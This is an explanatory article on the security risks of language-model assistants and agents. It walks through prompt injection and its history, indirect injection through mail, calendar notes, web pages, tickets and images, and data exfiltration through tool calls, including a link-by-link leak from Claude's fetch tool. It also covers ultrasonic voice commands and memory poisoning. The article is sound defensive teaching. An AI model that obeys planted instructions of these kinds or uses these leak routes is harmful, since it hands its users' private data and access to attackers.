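# Security risks of natural-language interfaces to computer systems

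## What is a natural-language interface, and how does it turn words into actions?

A natural-language interface is a part of a computer system that accepts instructions in ordinary human language. A person types or says what they want, and the software works out which operations would achieve it. Some of these interfaces only answer questions, while others take actions such as reading mail, searching files, resetting passwords and running code. Those that take actions matter most for network security, because anyone who can get text or speech into them may be able to trigger an action.

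Until recently, only the staff in an office acted on requests made in plain English. People can be slow, gullible or disgruntled, and organisations have spent decades developing rules to deal with this. Software that does some of the same work has some of the same problems, as well as a few new ones.

### Commands and sentences

For most of the history of computing, people had to give computers instructions in a command language, which has a fixed grammar. In the command shell of a Unix computer, `rm budget.txt` deletes the file budget.txt. Someone who types `remove budget.txt` instead will normally get an error message, and the file won't be deleted. The fixed grammar is inconvenient, but it lets the designer write down in advance every form of command the shell will accept and what each one does.

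The request "Get rid of last year's budget" can be read in several ways. The folder may hold three drafts, "last year" may mean the calendar year or the financial one, and "get rid of" could mean delete or archive. A natural-language interface accepts the request anyway, as it does requests that are misspelled, half in French or self-contradictory. It may ask which draft the user meant, or it may act on the most likely reading. A wrong guess can cause harm even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Safety in building agents*, lists ambiguous requests among the causes of unwanted actions, such as issuing a refund that breaks company policy or deleting information that should have been kept.

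### From text to tool call

In the systems discussed here, a language model does the interpreting. A language model is a program trained on text that continues a sequence of tokens. A token is a small chunk of text, often a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

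The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A one-paragraph reply takes a hundred or more of these rounds. Because of this randomness, the same request can produce different outputs, a source of variation that commands such as `rm` don't have.

A model's context window is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. The window has a maximum size and serves as the model's working memory during a task, so the model has no access to a fact about today's mail unless that fact is in the window. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software teams on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes this text as one growing document. The user adds some text, the model adds a continuation, and the user adds more, which looks to the user like a conversation.

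The document begins with the system prompt, text from whoever built or runs the service. It sets out what the assistant is for, what it should refuse and perhaps today's date. OpenAI's safety advice refers to "developer messages", which take precedence over what the user types.

So far this is text in, text out. Actions come in with the tool call, a structured request from a language model that other software carries out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's manual for programmers, breaks the exchange into five steps:

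1. The application sends the model a request, together with a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its fields.
3. The application runs the matching code.
4. The application sends the output back to the model in a second request.
5. The model returns an answer for the user, or more tool calls.

The model only produces text, such as a request to call send_mail with a particular address and body. The application, which holds the access rights, sends the email. A safeguard can therefore block a bad action after the model writes the request and before the application carries it out.

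The application describes each tool to the model in words, giving its name, a description of when to use it and a list of fields. According to OpenAI's manual, these definitions go into the system message and take up room in the context window. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. It also proposes testing the descriptions by checking whether an intern could use the tool correctly given only what the model gets (the "intern test").

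The old command language still exists beneath the natural-language interface. A tool call has to fit a fixed format, and OpenAI's sample code raises an error if the model names a function that does not exist. But this check comes after the model has guessed what the user wants. It can confirm that the "to" field of an outgoing message contains text, but not that the user wanted to write to that person.

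An agent is a language model that makes tool calls in a loop to complete a task. The application repeats steps two to five, and the document grows, until the model produces an answer without a tool call.

### One ordinary run

Tarn Lane Surveyors is an invented firm of thirty people. Its office manager, Joan Petrie, has an assistant with five tools: `read_mail`, `read_calendar`, `fetch_page`, `send_mail` and `create_meeting`. These let it read mail and calendar invitations, fetch and read pages at any web address, send mail, and invite outsiders to meetings. When the firm installed the assistant, Joan clicked a consent button that gave the application an access token, a string of characters the mail and calendar servers accept in place of her password. (This token is unrelated to the tokens a language model processes.) The application has no logins on outside sites and fetches web pages through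 a service account, an identity that belongs to the firm's software rather than to a person.

On Tuesday morning Joan types: "Summarise today's mail and arrange the meeting the client asked for."

1. **The request.** The context window holds the system prompt, the five tool definitions and Joan's sentence. The supplier of the software, the firm and Joan wrote all of it. The model outputs a call to `read_mail` with today's date. At this point the call is only text and uses nobody's permissions.

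2. **The mail.** The application checks the form of the call and runs it with Joan's access token. The server returns four messages: a colleague's question about holiday cover, a supplier's invoice, a trade newsletter, and a note from Peter Oduya of Fenwick Homes, a client. Oduya would like an hour at the site office this week to go through the drainage survey. He wants his architect there, gives her address, and links to a page with the site office's opening hours. The application adds all four messages to the window in full, below Joan's request. Three of the four authors work outside the firm.

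3. **The calendar and the web page.** The model, run again on the longer document, outputs two calls at once, which OpenAI's manual tells programmers to expect. `read_calendar` runs with Joan's access token and returns her week, including an invitation from the local planning office with a paragraph of notes from its organiser. `fetch_page` runs under the service account and returns the text of the Fenwick page. The window now also contains Joan's appointments, the planning office's notes and whatever Fenwick's web editor put on that page.

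4. **The meeting.** The site office closes at four on Thursday, and Joan is free from two. With the system prompt, the request, the mail, the calendar and the web page all in its window, the model outputs a call to `create_meeting`: Thursday, two to three, at the site office, with the addresses of Oduya and the architect. The application runs it with Joan's access token, so two people outside the firm receive an invitation in her name. OpenAI recommends that users approve every operation of this kind, reads included. Tarn Lane switched approvals off to save Joan time.

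5. **The answer.** The calendar server confirms the booking, and the application adds the confirmation to the window. The model outputs a short summary of the four messages and a line about Thursday. There is no further tool call, so the loop ends.

Nothing went wrong here. Joan got what she wanted, and `send_mail` was available all along without the task ever needing it.

Joan's request was eleven words long and left out which client, which day, where, and who else should come, so the model had to fill in those details from text other people had written. If the assistant could only summarize Oduya's message, it could not have looked up the opening hours or invited the architect. To be useful, it has to let a stranger's words influence what it does with Joan's access.

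### Some terms from security

CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an attacker as a party who acts with malicious intent to compromise an information system. An attacker may aim to steal data, corrupt it, or make a service unavailable.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into it or get something out. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes points where an attacker can affect the system without entering it. At Tarn Lane, Joan's inbox was part of the attack surface before the assistant was added, because a message could always carry a malicious attachment or a lie. Now the wording of a message can also affect what the assistant does, even if Joan never opens it.

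A privilege is something the system allows a particular user or program to do, such as reading a folder or sending from an address. Servers commonly keep these permissions in an access control list, which *Glossary* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) describes as a list of users or groups with the type of access each has. In the run above, the mail server looked up Joan's privileges because the application presented her access token. Programs that act with borrowed or extra privileges are an old worry in computer security. Such a program is called a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges misuses it.

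Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into breaking a security rule. For example, a caller might pretend to be Oduya and talk Joan into reading out another client's file. The closest counterpart in software is prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that a language model treats as an instruction, though how close the two are is disputed.

An insider is someone or something with authorised access that can harm the organisation, knowingly or not. Joan is an insider, whether she sells the client list or accidentally mails it to the wrong address. The assistant has no real motives, but it is also an insider by this definition because it has access to her mailbox.

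### How these interfaces spread

Natural-language interfaces are much older than the current software. In the early 1970s, William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR, which let geologists ask questions in English about the chemistry of the Apollo moon rocks. It translated each question into a formal database query. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) brought these interfaces to the public. The early versions mostly matched each request to a list of known intentions, such as setting a timer or playing a song, and filled in details such as the timer's length. They accepted almost any sentence but could perform only a small set of actions, which their designers had chosen.

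Language models removed much of that limit on interpreting requests, and tool calls then expanded the actions a request could trigger. When ChatGPT was released in late 2022, it only took in and produced text. In 2024 OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which makes tool calls follow a fixed format, and in March 2025 it released tools for building agents, including web search, file search and computer control. Other firms made similar changes. A shared standard called MCP now lets programmers connect a model to a mail system or an issue tracker without writing a new connection each time. *Agentic AI and Security* notes that some agents start without any request from the user, as when coding assistants read a project's files and settings, usually without mentioning it.

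Estimates of how many organisations use them depend on what one counts. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that 18% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026. About 35% used some form of AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also reports 18%, but for firms using any AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms adopt sooner.

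Neither survey distinguishes a chatbot that drafts letters from an assistant that can send them. The best recent figures on agents come from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents were describing their own employers, and the sample leans towards executives, so the trend among large firms is probably more reliable than the level. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, with fieldwork in early 2025, found a far lower starting point. It reported that 16% of businesses used AI and only 7% of those used agents, or roughly one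 business in a hundred.

Surveys of employers also miss AI tools that employees set up themselves. The ONS found that 55% of employees reported using AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Education accounts for some of the difference, but the ONS suggests that people may also be using these tools at work on their own initiative. A firm that has never bought an assistant like Joan's may therefore still have a few connected to its email.

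## Why can the software not reliably tell an instruction from the text it reads?

At Tarn Lane, Joan's request and Peter Oduya's email were in the same context window. Joan's request was an instruction, and the email was only supposed to supply information for carrying it out. An outsider who can write an email that works as an instruction can use Joan's access. Databases had a similar weakness for years until programmers found a fix, which relies on something a language model lacks.

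### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the command language of most databases. Suppose a website has a box for a username, and its programmer builds each database query by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks. When a visitor types `joan`, the finished query is:

`select * from users where username = 'joan'`

The database returns Joan's record. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends, but a visitor can type a quotation mark too. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gives the textbook case, in which the "username" consists of a closing quotation mark and then a second command. The finished query becomes:

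`select * from users where username = ''; drop table users;`

In this attack, called SQL injection, the second command deletes the whole table of users. The database is working correctly, because the text it received contains that command. Nothing in the text shows which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The programmer writes `select * from users where username = ?` and sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the question mark. The database never interprets that value as SQL, so if the visitor types SQL code, the database searches for a user with that code as a name and finds nobody.

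### How prompt injection got its name

Willison, a programmer, brought up SQL because he saw the same mistake in software built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which the text to be translated contained an instruction to ignore the translation prompt and output something else, and the model followed it. Developers were building real services the same way, joining their instructions to a stranger's text in a single string. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection".

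On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got the bot to reveal its instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work.

Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with instructions in one field and data in another. A reader told him that OpenAI already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but text in the input field could still take over the model. Although programmers could enter instructions and data separately, the model evidently did not keep them apart. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered the two-field solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with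 existing models.

These early attacks were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the interface. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attacker doesn't need access to the interface. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions in material that the model will later read on someone else's behalf, which lets the attacker misuse that person's service. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for instance, could read whatever web page a user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them.

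### One sequence of tokens

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning about comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, agrees in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that both attacks turn data into commands. But he worries that developers who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix.

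A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can send each to the right place. A language model handles all its text the same way, by predicting the next token from a single sequence. In Tarn Lane's case, Joan wrote the first few tokens after the system prompt and Oduya wrote a later stretch. The application has this information, but it can pass it on to an ordinary model only by adding more tokens, such as the label "this is an email", and an attacker can write tokens too.

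David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence both affect the model's prediction, and the model may follow the candidate's sentence instead of the recruiter's instruction.

He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He calls this "very possible", which is appropriately cautious because his argument is based on how models work and isn't a proof. He advises organisations to plan for successful attacks and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

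### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The idea of a confused deputy is much older. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes how data was lost about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write there.

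Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and couldn't specify which one it was using. Tymshare first let the program "switch hats", choosing one authority for each operation, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply one for their own file. The customer would have no capability for the billing file, so typing its name would achieve nothing.

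This works because the compiler has one piece of code that writes statistics and another that writes debugging output, so a programmer can give each piece the right capability. A language model is not divided this way. When the model at Tarn Lane outputs a call to `send_mail`, the call results from the system prompt, Joan's sentence and four emails together, and nothing records whose request it carries out. The firm could replace Joan's access token with narrower capabilities, such as permission to write only to existing clients. That would limit the damage, but a stranger's text could still affect how the assistant used the capabilities it still had.

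A stricter rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Once the assistant had read Oduya's email, it could do only what Oduya could. An attacker would gain nothing, but the assistant also could not put the meeting in Joan's calendar.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

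Developers have tried to teach models the distinction that the architecture lacks. The main method is the instruction hierarchy, in which the application labels each stretch of text with a role and training teaches the model which roles take precedence. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, which runs from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool. An email read through `read_mail` is tool output, so it has the lowest rank.

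They define the rule precisely. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then, for each role in turn:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets  
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose Tarn Lane's system prompt forbids sending client files outside the firm, and an email contains a request to send the Fenwick survey to a private address. The model cannot follow both, so it should ignore the request.

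But an email might ask only to add one more person to a meeting invitation. This doesn't conflict with anything the firm or Joan has said, so the rule, read literally, allows the request. The model should comply if Oduya is asking to add his architect, but not if an attacker is asking to add an accomplice. Even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would need some other way to tell these requests apart.

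Guo and colleagues train a model to follow higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones by having a second model attack it. Each exercise has a high-ranking instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed it. The second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to cause a violation, tries it on the model in training, and revises it several times. The training rewards responses that pass the check. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because otherwise the model could score well by refusing everything.

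The share of prompts on which OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, but nearly 12% of those attempts still succeeded. Training can make a bad tool call very unlikely by changing the probabilities of the tokens a model may output, but it adds no step that rejects one. A parameterised query does not depend on such probabilities.

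Without such training, results on smaller models are much worse. On *IHEval*, a 2025 test summarised in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gave six models two competing tasks. Before extra training, they produced exactly the response the higher-ranking task required in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. The measure is harsh because a model that picks the right task but does it badly also fails.

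A model can identify the right instruction and still fail to follow it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with what it then does. In one type of failure, the model identifies the correct instruction in its reasoning, but its final answer or tool call departs from that instruction.

### What the labels do inside the model

The hierarchy depends on the role labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels, separators and written warnings as useful engineering, but says they don't create a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why they don't.

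Researchers put the same passages of ordinary web text inside different role labels. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numerical state to detect which label surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to real conversations whose labels they had removed or replaced with false ones.

The style of the text mattered more than the label. When the researchers relabelled users' messages as tool output, the classifier still assigned them a 76–88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. So inside these models, an email written like a user's request looks much like a request from the user.

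Attacks tended to succeed more often when the planted command looked more like user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least resemblance and 70% of the time in the group with the most. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar ones. In another of their tests, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, but a disguised version of the same command succeeded 56–70% of the time.

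The study examined the internal states of only four models, all far smaller than the largest in use, and other models may represent roles more distinctly. Still, the results make it hard to treat a role label as proof of where text came from.

### Separating the two inside the model

If text labels are too weak, developers could build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this at the first step of processing, where the model converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding whether it comes from Joan or from an email. ASIDE takes the embedding of each token that the application has classified as data and rotates its numbers in pairs by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). An attacker can't undo this by writing different text,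 because the application decides which tokens to rotate.

The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on ordinary examples, without training them to resist attacks. They placed a stray instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the stray instruction in the instruction part and ignored it in the data part. ASIDE raised these scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary models with text labels.

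The effect on attacks was smaller. On average, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. In one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data using the model's internal state, starting from the first layer. Yet the attack success rate for this model fell only from 43.3% to 41.3% on the harder set of tests.

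Ye and colleagues argue that a robust defence needs a boundary between roles that survives inside the model. The Llama result suggests that such a boundary isn't enough by itself, because the model had the information about which text was data and still followed the planted instruction in many cases. A database engine, by contrast, has no means of running a value as a command. The ASIDE tests used single exchanges and fixed attacks, which are easier to withstand than a persistent attacker.

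*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, goes further than David C and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data and enforce no separation between them. Part of the argument is that a sentence has endless paraphrases and training can cover only some of them. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't rule out very low failure rates or the possibility that a different architecture could do better.

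It isn't clear what that architecture would look like, because completely separating instructions from the text the assistant reads would make the assistant useless. Oduya's email has to affect the time, place and guest list, but it must not affect the goal of the task or the assistant's permissions. Nobody has yet shown how to make a model follow this rule every time.

### No grammar to check against

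A firm might inspect text before it reaches the context window instead of relying on the model. Programs have long checked their inputs this way. A date field, for example, accepts a day, a month and a year and rejects everything else. The check can be complete because a formal grammar, a written set of rules, defines every acceptable input.

Ordinary English has no grammar that separates instructions from other text, and such a grammar wouldn't help much, because "Please add my colleague to the invitation" is a valid sentence whether a client or an attacker writes it. *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, contrasts this problem with ordinary input checks, since the model interprets the text correctly but has no reliable way to tell trusted intent from untrusted. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases may catch many attacks, but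 it can't guarantee that a message is safe because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword those phrases in infinitely many ways.

Checking a language model's output is more promising than checking its input. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, studies how attackers exploit the code that interprets a program's input. Complicated input-handling code can become a "weird machine", which an attacker can program with carefully chosen data. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, Max von Hippel and Evan Miyazono apply this idea to what language models produce. A tool call has a formal structure, so the application can check it. For example, if the model writes database queries, the application can accept only those in a restricted version of SQL that has no command for deleting anything.

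This recovers some of the certainty of the parameterised query, but the application still can't check whether Joan wanted the action.

### Orders that go wrong without an attacker

Even if a model took orders only from the right people, it could still misinterpret them. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army Research Centre, Jamie Freestone attributes this to the fact that expressions in human language often have several meanings and listeners rely on context to choose between them. Programming languages avoid both problems by giving each expression one meaning and requiring the programmer to state everything explicitly.

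Freestone imagines someone asking an agent to book a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday", around 7. That could mean this coming Wednesday or the one after, and seven in the morning or in the evening. If the agent guesses instead of asking, it has to enter one date and one flight in the airline's system, and nothing in the order shows that the request was ambiguous.

Armies have long had this problem. Freestone cites the Charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, where officers misread vague orders with disastrous results. Modern forces use standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message. They also rely on unstated assumptions, for example that a commander wants to avoid casualties. Similarly, Joan assumes without saying so that the assistant won't cancel a site visit to make room for a meeting.

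Freestone concludes that models will improve but natural language will remain ambiguous, and recommends that the Australian Army limit these systems to low-stakes work such as summarising and translation. Freestone argues from linguistics and military history and doesn't measure how often agents misread orders. People also use natural language to run armies and offices, so ambiguity alone can't show that a machine is unfit to take orders. Freestone responds that soldiers share training and background and face consequences for their mistakes.

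Customisation can supply some of the missing background. An assistant that had read several years of Joan's mail would probably make better guesses about which client she meant. Freestone accepts that customisation helps but notes that it requires access to more sensitive data. The model would also read more text written by outsiders, so reducing ambiguity this way could increase the risk of prompt injection.

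Freestone also recommends back-briefing, in which the system restates an order in its own words before acting. Tarn Lane's assistant might ask Joan to confirm a meeting with Fenwick Homes at the site office on Thursday from two to three, with Oduya and his architect. Joan would notice if she had meant a different client. Back-briefing slows the assistant down, though, and Tarn Lane switched approvals off to save time. Joan's "yes" also doesn't guarantee the outcome, since, as Freestone warns, an agent can describe the right action and then fail to carry it out.

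## How do these systems change the points where a network can be attacked?

Before Tarn Lane installed its assistant, an attacker who wanted the client files had to get malicious code onto one of the firm's computers, log in with a stolen password, or talk a member of staff into helping. The firm bought security software to stop the first two. Now an attacker may only need to put a sentence where the assistant will read it, and most of that software doesn't check for such sentences.

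### What the usual controls check

A firewall sits between the firm's network and the internet and allows or blocks connections, based mainly on the addresses at each end, the port number and the type of traffic. The firm has to receive mail, so the firewall lets it through. A mail filter then checks whether the sending server may send for that domain, whether the sender has a history of spam, and whether the message has a dangerous attachment or a link to a known bad site. Malware scanners compare files with signatures, which are patterns of bytes from known malicious programs. Many scanners also watch running programs for suspicious behaviour.

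Suppose an attacker writes to Joan from an ordinary webmail account, posing as a subcontractor on the Fenwick job. The attacker asks a routine question about drainage and adds a sentence requesting the Fenwick file. The message has no attachment or link, and the webmail company's server is authorized to send it. The scanner finds no malicious code because the harmful part is an English sentence that does nothing until a model with Joan's access reads it. A filter that analyzes wording might stop this message, but not reliably.

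The theft is just as hard to spot when the file leaves the firm. The application presents Joan's access token to the mail server, which confirms that the token is valid and that Joan may send mail. The file travels over the same encrypted connection as the rest of the firm's mail, and the log records a message from Joan's account. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia makes the general point in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that traditional controls may have no malware, stolen password or compromised account to find. Some firms also scan outgoing mail for card numbers or confidential documents. A scan might catch the whole file, but a reworded summary would be much harder to catch.

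### Where outside text gets in

A source is a place where the model takes in text that an outsider could have written. A sink is an action through which the model can send data out or cause harm. Programmers have long used these terms when tracing whether a website visitor's input can reach a dangerous command. Nearly anything a language model can read may be a source.

Email is the most open point of attack, since anyone who knows the address can send a message. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison imagines an attacker who emails the assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages. Those would let the attacker into accounts that the assistant can't reach.

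Calendar invitations contain a title, a location and the organiser's notes, and some calendars show an invitation before the recipient has accepted it. Joan might be wary of a strange email but never read the notes under a meeting, and `read_calendar` puts those notes in the context window whether or not she has read them.

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page has to wait for an assistant to visit, but can choose a page that an assistant is likely to need. Willison reports in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the security firm PromptArmor hid an instruction in one-pixel type in a guide for programmers, and Google's coding tool Antigravity followed it. A site can also show different text to software and to people. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes an attack from July 2026 in which Ayush Paul's web server sent the planted text only to visitors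 that identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude, so a person who opened the same page to check it would have found nothing wrong.

A shared document can have several authors. A file on Tarn Lane's own drive may contain a paragraph from a client, or text hidden in white on a white background, so the file's location is poor evidence of who wrote everything in it.

Support tickets have a similar problem, because software often copies them from a public form into an internal system. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a company whose internal issue tracker, Jira, automatically imported tickets from the public. An attacker submitted a ticket telling the model to look for access tokens, which are easy to recognise from their opening characters, and to post any it found as a comment on the ticket. The public could read those comments. Whoever linked the two systems probably never considered that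 a language model would read the tickets.

Images can contain written instructions too. The same guide cites a report on two AI browsers that followed instructions in an image even though the text's contrast was too low for people to see it.

Attacks through sound are older than the current assistants. In 2017 researchers at Zhejiang University published DolphinAttack, which gave voice assistants commands that people nearby couldn't hear. They used the recorded voice m(t) to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, above 20 kHz:

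s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

A microphone's circuits aren't perfectly linear, so their output includes a small amount of the square of this signal:

s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft)

The device filters out the second term because its frequency is far too high. The first term contains m(t), the spoken command, at a normal pitch. The attack worked on Siri, Alexa and several others, but only from within a couple of metres. Those assistants could do little beyond placing calls or opening websites, so a voice interface with Joan's access would be a better target. Faking an audible command may be easier now. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes cloned voices of authorised operators among the threats to industrial systems. Speech recognition produces the same transcript from the real voice and the clone, so the system needs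 a separate check on who is speaking.

Tool descriptions are easy to forget because nobody at the firm reads them. The connector's supplier writes them, an update can change them, and the application may place them in the system message next to the firm's own instructions. Hatami and colleagues cite a malicious update to an MCP connector that secretly copied every email it processed to an attacker. The connector's code could do that without deceiving any model, so this is an old kind of software supply-chain attack, now carried out through a connector.

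Two more sources, the assistant's stored notes and messages from other agents, contain text that a model wrote. That text can include instructions the model copied from an outsider.

### Where data gets out

The obvious way to steal data from Tarn Lane is through `send_mail`. `create_meeting` works nearly as well, because an invitation has room for notes and can go to guests outside the firm.

`fetch_page` can leak data even though it appears only to read. To request a page, the application has to send the page's address to the website, and an address can include almost any text. If the model asks for a page whose address ends in a client's phone number, the website's owner can read the number in the server log. An image in the assistant's answer can leak data in the same way when it loads on Joan's screen, and so can a link that she clicks. *Agentic AI and Security* also lists replies to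 comments, which can leak data when a discussion that seems private turns out to be public.

Paul's attack on Claude exploited a small gap in the restrictions on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic had tried to prevent the model from composing addresses that contained private data by limiting the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and his planted text led the model to spell out the user's name one link at a time. Every address was a real page on his site, and the order of the visits revealed the data. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

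Other sinks cause damage without sending data out. An agent may be able to delete a file, pay an invoice or run a program. Even a plain summary can do harm if it gives Joan false bank details and she makes the payment herself.

### Counting the paths

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an assistant is vulnerable to data theft. The three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who can reach an assistant with all three may be able to steal the data, and removing any one of them blocks the theft. His example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This one connector can read private code, read public bug reports that anyone may file, and publish proposed changes. Tarn Lane's assistant also has all three parts.

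Source and sink analysis takes longer and gives more detail. The reviewer lists every source and sink, pairs them up, and asks whether the work needs each pair and what would stop an attacker from using it. At Tarn Lane the sources are mail, invitations and web pages, and the sinks are outgoing mail, new meetings and web requests. These make nine pairs, including some that few people would think of, such as an instruction in a meeting's notes that triggers a web request containing a client's address.

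Now the firm connects its shared drive, where clients can edit documents and the assistant can share files. This connector is both a source and a sink, so there are now four of each and sixteen pairs. In general, s sources and k sinks make s × k pairs, and a connector that both reads and writes adds s + k + 1 more. The first such connector at Tarn Lane adds seven pairs and the next would add nine, although the approver ticks one box each time. Joan's Tuesday task never used `send_mail`, and removing that tool would reduce the sixteen pairs to twelve.

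The count gives every pair equal weight, but pairs differ in risk. Anyone can write to Joan, but only clients can edit the shared drive, and a path matters little if the assistant has nothing worth stealing. The count also leaves out the chance that the model will follow an attacker's instructions. Willison reports a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his assistant by emailing it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with written rules against acting on email, and all 6,000 attempts failed even though the path was open throughout. Willison was impressed but still wouldn't use such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

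The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker can get a file deleted if the system reads untrusted content and has a delete tool, even if it has no way to send data out.

Both methods can also miss routes with more than one step. A planted sentence may go from an email into the assistant's memory and reach a sink a month later, or go to another agent and reach a sink that Joan's assistant doesn't have.

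### Text that stays

An assistant without memory starts each task with a fresh context window, so a planted instruction stops working unless the assistant rereads the message containing it. Many assistants now save notes between sessions and load them into later context windows. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false fact or an instruction in those notes.

Suppose the fake subcontractor's email in March leads the assistant to save a note that all Fenwick surveys should also go to a second address. When Joan asks it in April to send Fenwick the finished survey, its context window contains her request and the note, which looks like one of her own preferences, so it sends the survey to both addresses. The attacker does nothing in April, and someone who checked that day's mail would find no attack. Kasabji concludes that testing an assistant in a single session gives little idea of what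 it may do after weeks of accumulated memory.

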